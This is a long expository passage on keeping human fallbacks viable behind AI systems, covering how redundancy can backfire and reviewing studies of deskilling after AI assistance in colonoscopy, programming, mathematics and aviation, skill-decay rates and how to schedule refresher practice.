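Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add parts and connections to a system, which create new ways for small faults to combine. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The same objection applies to AI gateways. If the main AI fails on 1 shift in 1,000 and the gateway on 1 in 2,000, adding suppliers behind the gateway can at most halve the service's failure rate. Designers can keep the gateway simple and give staff a way to bypass it, but adding a backup still adds something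 that can fail.

Redundancy also hides faults. If three systems vote on each output and one breaks, the other two outvote it and the service looks healthy until a second one breaks. The remedy is to log every disagreement and investigate it as a fault, though this won't reveal an error all three share.

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised further objections in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asked whether nuclear sites would be safer with more guards after the attacks of September 2001. A larger force is more likely to include someone who will help an attacker. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each guard, a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one such person. Likewise, every backup supplier with access to patient records gives attackers another way in. A hospital can limit each supplier's access, but the backup still needs enough access to do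 its job.

Sagan also warned of *social shirking*, in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert. A radiologist who knows that an AI will check the same scan may look less carefully, while the AI's developer counts on the radiologist to catch its mistakes. The hospital can have the radiologist record a finding before seeing the AI's, and can count the radiologist's and the AI's misses separately, but the radiologist will still know that a second check exists.

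Sagan's remaining concern was *overcompensation*, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. A grid operator with two AI forecasts might keep fewer spare power stations running, and so use up the safety the second forecast had added. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it grew. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures, though a simulation can't show how often these problems occur in real organisations. Engineers have little control over overcompensation because managers decide how much to keep in reserve. Managers can set a minimum reserve before they install the backup, and require the same evidence to lower it as they would without the backup.

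## Whether AI assistance weakens professional skill

Many fallbacks end with a person taking over, so they depend on how well people can work without the AI after months or years of using it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few researchers have measured such a loss directly, and their results conflict.

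### Four explanations for a worse result

Suppose a radiologist found 90 of every 100 tumours before the department bought an AI, and now finds 80 when the AI is down. The radiologist may have lost some ability through lack of practice, which is deskilling. Or they may be just as able but look less carefully because they are used to the AI catching tumours they miss. The radiologist may also not have changed at all if the scans have become harder to read. If the person who finds 80 is instead a newcomer who trained with the AI, another possibility is never-skilling, which means they never fully developed the ability.

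The remedy for worse performance without AI depends on the cause. People who have lost a skill need practice, and those who never learned it need to be taught from the beginning. If they are making too little effort, a clear warning that the AI is off may be enough. If the scans were harder, no training is needed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes the risk of *mis-skilling*, in which people pick up the AI's mistakes, but the studies below did not set out to measure it.

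### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

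*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. Doctors performed 795 of these in the three months before and 648 in the three months after, when the AI was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

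The patients changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found a fall in the detection rate (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change). But they could adjust only partly for the reason for the colonoscopy, because they did not know it for 37% of the patients.

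Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4% and gives a further reason for doubt. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, detection would have fallen both with the AI and without it. The figures also fit the researchers' own suggestion that doctors became less vigilant and the AI made up for only part of this. If they are right, some trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already declined because of AI.

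Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected that the paper leaves it unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The paper also does not report withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled the camera out. With nearly twice as many patients, the doctors may have hurried. Zhou added that their detection rate was low compared with the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

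Another published objection, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats, has weak support. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but the figures imply only about 49 before and 41 after, too few to reveal a fall of a fifth in the rate.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the fourteen men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. More ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones even when nothing has changed, and the researchers accept that this may explain part of the drop at those centres.

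In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but called it "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the original researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

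### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

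| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the trial found neither a lasting gain nor a loss of skill after it was removed. Their rate after removal was almost the same as at the start once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors (an odds ratio of 1.03). The unadjusted rate was higher, but the doctors with the lowest initial rates performed few of the last colonoscopies.

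The study could still have missed a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice between the first phase and the last, which might have hidden any harm the AI did to their skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case removing it would have had little effect. Doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye, which is less reliable than the laboratory tests that confirm an adenoma.

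### Whether both results can be true

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. A doctor who will have AI again the next day might keep looking at the screen in the way that suits working with it. That would be a change in habit or effort, and the doctor would still have the skill.

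A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Its 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) therefore also worked both with and without AI. Across 4,712 procedures on matched patients, the detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25% kept improving.

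This study covers only one hospital, and the team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Surprisingly, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, as the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but the two groups of patients may also have differed despite the matching.

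A simpler way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results is that both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and from 0.76 to 1.12 for Norway's experienced doctors, so a true value of 0.8 would fit both. At that value, a doctor who used to find a growth in 28% of patients would now find one in about 24%. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different kinds of growth and the Norwegian figure isn't adjusted for changes in the patients. If such changes explain much of the Polish fall, there may have been no loss of skill.

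### Skills that people never learned

Trials that give everyone the same test avoid the problem of changing patients. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial in which 52 software engineers did two programming tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. On a quiz about Trio afterwards, taken without AI, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs when an AI's code fails. The engineers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

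The engineers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which may be why they learned more. How people used the AI may matter too. Those who left the writing or debugging to it averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. But these groups had between two and seven members, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may simply have asked more questions. Six of the engineers without AI and three of those with it got full marks on a preliminary test of related knowledge, which may have slightly widened the overall gap in quiz scores. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how much anyone remembered later.

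A much larger trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) points the same way. As *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises it, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the harm largely disappeared with a version of GPT-4 built to guide students.

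Other experiments found that people learned more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised robot-assisted stitching while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, and they stayed ahead of the other trainees in tests without it. For an older precedent, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, though a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate.

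These trials differ in what the AI left for the learner to do. Trainees still have to make a movement themselves after a tool shows them how, whereas an engineer has nothing to work out when an assistant writes the code. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged learners to hand less of the work to an AI. When these learners later worked without AI, they scored close to, but not above, people who had never had it.

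### Lower effort when the AI is gone

People who have used an AI can do worse without it even if they have kept the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults. In the largest, participants solved three easy fraction problems alone, and then a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant for the next eleven. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

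Another experiment with fractions produced a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which the AI had solved for many of its users. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak solvers probably remained among the AI users.

Participants could skip any question and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so a skip suggests that they weren't trying. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of questions, compared with 1% for the group without AI. In the largest fractions experiment, they skipped 10% compared with 7%, which could be chance. Even if they would have got all the extra skipped questions right, skipping would explain only about half of each gap in scores. Careless answers may explain some of the rest, and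 so may practice, because the group without AI had just worked through the earlier problems by themselves.

Ten or fifteen minutes with an AI can hardly erase an adult's knowledge of fractions, so the study by Liu and colleagues is better evidence of reduced effort and missed practice than of lost skill. It may exaggerate what would happen at work, because participants were paid the same whatever they answered, whereas a doctor treating a patient has strong reasons to try. The study also tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

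### Ten years with an accounting system

The clearest case of lost skill involves software without AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants at a firm that had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that by the time the firm lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This case is much closer than a fifteen-minute experiment to the position of a power company or hospital that has used an AI for years. But some of the accountants may have joined after the system arrived and never learned the old method. A single firm also can't show how often skills weaken or how quickly.

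### Radiology and pathology

Evidence from other branches of medicine is scarcer still. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of doctors in any specialty. The search found only one study of unaided performance after exposure to AI, the Polish one. It found no such measurement for radiologists or pathologists, but it missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed others. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, likewise reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

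Radiologists could plausibly protect their skill by reading each scan alone before they see the AI's marks, because this keeps them practising. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of the search for small lumps in lung scans, distinguishes this approach from showing the marks from the start. Reading alone first added an average of 78 seconds per scan, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no delay. No one has tested whether this approach preserves skill over the years.

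### What each study can detect

The table shows how far each design can separate the four explanations.

| Study | A worse unaided result could mean | It could hardly mean |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Lost skill, less effort or different patients | Skill never learned, because all the doctors were experienced |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Lost skill that lasted, or different patients | Low effort that ended when the AI went |
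| Okumura and colleagues | Lost skill, less effort or different patients | Skill never learned, because the study left out novices |
| Shen and Tamkin | Skill never learned, or less effort in the quiz | Lost skill, because the library was new to everyone |
| Bastani and colleagues | Skill never learned, or less effort in the exam | Different questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Less effort, or missed practice | Lost skill, because the session was so short |
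| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Lost skill, or skill that newer staff never learned | Harder cases, because the tasks were routine |

An organisation can distinguish between these explanations better than most of these studies did if it starts testing staff before it introduces the AI. A hospital could have its radiologists read a set of old scans with known answers, then repeat the test a year later with different scans of the same difficulty. Changes in the hospital's patients would then not affect the comparison. Telling the radiologists that the result matters, and timing them, would show whether they were trying. The first test would also record each radiologist's initial skill, so the hospital could tell lost skill from skill never learned.

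The test needs about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of showing a fall in a hospital's detection rate from 28% to 22%. Results for one doctor are much less certain, because with 100 procedures before and 100 after, the rate can easily move by 12 points by chance. In the Norwegian trial, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which is what chance would produce if the AI had no effect.

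### What a manager can infer

Good results with AI don't show that staff could manage without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game first with an AI's help and then alone. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. As a group, the people who had used the AI had no reliable advantage when playing alone over people who had never had help, yet they rated their unaided play more highly. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they could later do alone. Managers therefore need to measure unaided work separately rather than rely on how confident staff say they feel.

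A manager can reasonably assume that newcomers who let an AI do the work will learn less of it. The trials that support this were short but randomised, and their results fit Bainbridge's argument about learning through use. Some newcomers learned more with an AI, so they need not avoid it altogether. The risk may be greater with newer tools. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and Anthropic expects AI agents that carry out whole coding tasks to have a stronger effect on learning.

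The evidence doesn't establish how much skill, if any, experienced staff lose by using AI. A manager has no basis for telling a hospital board that AI will reduce its doctors' detection rate by a fifth, or that the Norwegian trial has shown their skills to be safe. The AI in the colonoscopy studies also only marks spots on a screen while the doctor does everything else, so the results are weak evidence about a control room where the AI makes the whole forecast.

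A possible loss of skill is not enough reason to remove an AI that works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Removing the AI would deny patients that benefit every day to protect performance on the few days when it is down. If unaided results fall, then before paying for retraining the manager should check whether the cases have changed and whether people are trying.

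## Choosing which skills to keep and how often to practise them

Practice without the AI takes time from other work, so an organisation has to choose which skills to practise. Staff should keep a skill if the fallback depends on it and they couldn't relearn it in time to prevent harm. They should also keep the skills they need to judge the AI, because they use those whenever it runs. The organisation can let other skills lapse.

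In the control room from the opening example, the fallback depends on someone who can use the old spreadsheet. Anyone on shift could learn that in half an hour from written instructions, and tomorrow's forecast isn't due for hours, so the organisation only has to keep the instructions up to date. Operators take several summers to learn to judge how much further demand climbs after three hot nights. They need that judgement to correct the spreadsheet's forecast and to notice when the AI's forecast is five gigawatts too low. Nobody needs to stay good at adding up each district's demand by hand, because the spreadsheet does that.

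People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A review by the research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment with 538 students in which those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. Fast relearning doesn't help if the first attempt matters. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives. An estimate of relearning time should also include the time to find someone who can still teach the skill.

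### How quickly unused skills fade

The largest analysis of skill loss, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), covers skills that involve movement, such as CPR, surgery and typing. It combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period of little or no use of the skill. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, about 13 months when they measured speed, and about 11 months when they measured a mix of the two.

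The analysis grew out of Tatel's doctoral dissertation, which estimates that people keep 68% of their gain in accuracy after three months, 52% after six and 20% after a year. They kept accuracy better on real tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and better when they could use the skill occasionally. But nearly half of the intervals studied were a week or less, so the figures for longer periods are less certain. The true losses may also be larger, because many studies reported only an average over several attempts, and people start to relearn during the test.

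An earlier analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), is more relevant to mental skills. It combined 189 results from 53 articles and found almost no loss straight after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, which would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. Averaged over all intervals, people lost more skill at tasks that consisted mainly of thinking and deciding (1.15 standard deviations) than at physical tasks (0.75). Accuracy again declined more than speed.

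Reading a scan or forecasting demand is mostly mental work, so people might lose these skills faster than the 2025 figures suggest. However, 88% of the results in the 1998 analysis came from laboratory studies, where few participants have twenty years of experience with the task, so the analysis may not apply to experienced staff.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers took away different parts of the automation.

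The pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft. In one test they flew without the autopilot or the *flight director*, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Only two of the sixteen ever practised flying this way. During the arrival they went off course on 1 of 48 occasions. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance.

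The pilots had more trouble when some of the automation stayed on. During a *missed approach*, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, pilots who steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything by hand.

Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route automatically, and had the pilots navigate by VOR, the radio beacons that the FAA keeps as a backup for GPS. All sixteen had learned to do this early in their careers, and none still practised it. Only one flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.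 Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. They made the serious errors because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that would normally warn the crew, then made instruments fail. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but only eleven checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked. When the heading indicator gave a false reading, fifteen noticed, ten cross-checked and six strayed from their heading.

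In the hardest failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All sixteen pilots noticed, but fifteen flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

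About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. In the navigation test, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). The researchers found no such link for hand flying. They suggest that pilots keep their skill if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose it if they don't.

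That explanation is plausible, but a study of sixteen volunteers can't establish it. A generally careless pilot might both daydream more and navigate worse. Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the study also can't show how much skill each had lost.

A larger study did find that pilots' fine control had declined. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make two or three landings a month, kept to the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

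The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the path. A long-haul pilot may be less precise than a short-haul pilot and still land safely. Losing navigation and diagnosis skills is more serious for a fallback, because an organisation can easily overlook the loss. A manager who watched these pilots hand-fly an approach would probably have concluded that they could manage without the computer.

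### Working out a refresher interval

If people lose the same proportion of a skill every month, the time until they have only a share *r* of it left is

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*r*),

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which they lose half. To keep 80% of a gain in accuracy with a half-life of 6.5 months, they would have to practise every 6.5 × log₂(1.25) = 2.1 months, or about every two months.

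| Share of the training gain to keep | Months between sessions, accuracy | Months between sessions, speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 13.0 |

The share refers to what people gained in training. If training raised someone's score from 60% to 90%, they must score at least 84% to keep 80% of the gain.

Operators with limited practice time cannot keep every skill sharp. Suppose each operator can spare six one-hour sessions a year, and one session fully restores one skill. Six sessions on a single skill would keep it above about 80% of its full level. If the operator spread the sessions over six skills, each skill would get one session a year and fall to 28% before the next.

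The answer also depends on the assumption that loss is exponential. Tatel's dissertation instead fits a straight line that begins with a drop of about a sixth of the gain. On that line, people would fall below 80% in less than three weeks. But the size of the first drop is uncertain, and a small change in it changes the answer by weeks.

Research on resuscitation gives a rough check on practice intervals, because staff may go months without needing the skill. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six, with average overall scores of 96% and 95%. Compressions were deep enough 83% of the time with the shorter interval and 75% with the longer one, but both estimates are imprecise. A review of CPR on children, *What can be learned from the literature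 about intervals and strategies*, favours practising at least monthly. It reports that even two minutes a month may help, but warns that frequent sessions cost more and that many people drop out.

*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, another review, found that people kept their skill better after repeated sessions than after a single long one. Many of the studies it covers followed people for only a short time, and several had a moderate or high risk of bias.

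Skill may also fade more slowly in the long run than a straight line implies. Tatel's line for accuracy reaches zero after about sixteen months. But in *Retention of Critical Procedural Skills After Simulation Training*, a review of studies on emergency procedures, Legoux, Gerein and colleagues (2020) found that people still did better than before their training in all four studies that made this comparison after a year or more.

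### Adjusting the interval for experts

Most of these figures come from people who trained for hours or days and then stopped. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years should lose skill more slowly, having had far more practice and still looking at scans every day, even with an AI.

Evidence is mixed on whether extra practice helps people retain a skill. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews in describing it as apparently the most important factor in retention, but their own analysis found only a weak effect, and few of the studies they analysed reported the amount of practice. In another experiment that MITRE describes, students practised keeping a moving target in view for either one hour or eight. Those who practised for eight hours, which is still very little compared with a career, performed better at first, but after two years without practice the two groups did equally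 well.

Casner and colleagues' results suggest that experts may retain practised movements for years. If so, a session every two months would be more than enough for those skills. The same pilots' navigation and diagnosis skills had declined despite their long experience. For mental skills like these, two months is a reasonable starting point, but no study has established it as the right interval for experts.

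An organisation can use its own test results to find a better interval between practice sessions. Each session can begin with a short test, before anyone has warmed up. If people still score well above the target, the next interval can be longer, and if they fall short, it should be shorter. Experts' confidence in their skills is a poor guide here too. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a study in which 30 airline pilots thought they were still highly skilled at flying on instruments. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on all five was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

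### Practising during ordinary work

The most direct way to practise a skill is to switch the AI off for a session. Doctors in both the Japanese and the Polish colonoscopy studies alternated between working with and without AI, but the results conflicted. Neither study gave some doctors more unaided work than others, so the studies can't show how much is enough.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated 100 people working with an AI and varied how much they had to practise without it. Their capability settled at 0.16 with no required practice, 0.22 when they had to do a tenth of their tasks without AI, 0.31 at a fifth and 0.53 at two fifths. Each extra tenth helped more than the one before. This pattern follows from the model's equations, and real staff might instead gain most from the first few sessions, so the results are not a sound basis for a practice schedule.

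People practising a skill also need to find out whether they were right. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI, with feedback and increasingly difficult tasks, though it did not test such a programme. Some jobs provide feedback naturally. A forecaster knows by evening how high demand was, but a radiologist who overlooks a small bleed may never hear about it. Radiologists therefore need to practise partly on old scans whose correct findings are known.

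Rotation gives people practice by moving them to work that still requires the skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that long-haul pilots could switch more often to short-haul flights, where they would make more landings. A hospital could rotate its doctors through one room without AI. An organisation can also keep only some of its staff in practice. If a control room needs one capable forecaster per shift, it could train three on each team to cover illness and holidays. It would have to train replacements before those people left.

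### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

People can also practise while using the AI by recording their own answer before they see the AI's, as radiologists can with scans. Comparing the two gives them quick feedback, although the AI's answer may be the wrong one.

Doctors who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's still seem to benefit from using it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial measured diagnosis rather than skill retention, so it doesn't show that forming an opinion first keeps doctors in practice.

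The AI should reach its own answer before it sees the doctor's, because its agreement is worthless as a check if it simply follows the doctor. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant that asks inexperienced clinicians whether they want to share their assessment before it analyses the case. According to the title, such input can steer the AI towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones.

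A variation is an AI that stays silent unless it disagrees with a decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied such a system in real clinics, where it gave a red alert for what it classed as a serious problem. Over time, clinicians made fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it. But they still had the AI, so the study doesn't show how they would do without it. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved also got worse again towards the end of the study.

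### Assistants that encourage people to think

Another approach leaves the AI on and tries to change how people use it. *Metacognitive feedback* makes people aware of how much of the thinking they do themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this feedback in August 2026 on 704 adults in Britain, who practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six more alone. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave hints freely but gave the full answer only if asked.

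After each practice problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for no more than guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the notes and the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score afterwards without AI |
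|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a problem later without AI (1.51). Across the groups with AI, people who got feedback scored about 66% and the others 60%. The points had no reliable effect on either outcome. People working for points used the assistant less often, but when they did, they still mostly asked for the full answer.

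The evidence for better scores is weak. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes no effect. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test only for an improvement. Participants solved the six problems straight after the practice, and working with fractions is very different from emergency medicine. They were also learning or refreshing a simple skill, so the experiment can't show that feedback would keep an expert in practice for years.

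*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* also found that how much people thought for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help. In that experiment, people used the AI more when requests were cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone. The paper suggests designing assistants that delay help, give partial hints or encourage people to try first.

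Other designs are meant to teach people while they work. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes this for tasks in which a person and an AI share the controls, such as high-performance driving. The AI guides the person into situations they can learn from while keeping performance high. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes giving programmers a teaching assistant, separate from the AI that writes their code, that interrupts only when there is something worth learning.

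An assistant like this suits routine work, where a half-minute delay does no harm. The delay would be a nuisance in an emergency, so staff need a way to get the answer immediately.

### Trainees

A session every two months is far too little for trainees, who still have to acquire the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand flying depends on pilots having mastered it early on, and may no longer hold if flight schools teach less of it. Friedrich (2021) cites a similar warning from 1995 that pilots who start out on highly automated flight decks may never get the chance to develop much manual skill.

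One remedy is to require trainees to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before they get access to the AI. The number alone doesn't ensure skill, because someone can work through 200 scans without learning much, especially if few of them show anything wrong. It is better to require a standard of performance as well. A hospital might require a trainee to read 200 head scans alone and then find at least 45 of the 50 bleeds in a separate test set.

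*Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) combined studies of medical training on simulators. Trainees who had to reach a set level of competence became considerably more skilled than those who did not have to. The benefits for their later work and for patients were smaller. The studies did not test when to introduce AI, but they support letting trainees move on when they reach the standard rather than on a fixed date.

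Trainees are poor judges of when they are ready. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had questioned and examined simulated patients. It also cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. A supervisor therefore has to decide when trainees are ready, and has to do so early.

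Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by what the individual trainee can do. AI may take over a task the trainee knows nothing about, support one the trainee is still learning, or extend what the trainee can do in one already mastered. Some tasks remain closed to AI because they need human judgement or because trainees would lose too much by not doing them. Usefully, a task can change category as the trainee improves, though the scheme is still untested. But a trainee who hands over every unfamiliar task may never start learning some of them, so the supervisor should first exclude any that use skills the organisation has decided to keep.

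### The cost of a practice rota

Practice can harm patients or customers, because they may get a worse result while the AI is off. The invented figures below show how to weigh this for the imaging department with the sample map.

Suppose twelve radiologists each practise on 40 head scans every two months. That makes 2,880 scans a year, of which a tenth, or 288, show a brain bleed. A radiologist misses 4% of bleeds when working with the AI and 8% when working alone.

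| Way of practising | Extra radiologist time a year | Extra bleeds missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| New patients' scans with the AI off | Almost none | 12 |
| New patients' scans, with the AI's answer shown after the radiologist records one | 62 hours | About 0 |
| Old scans with known answers | 96 hours | 0 |

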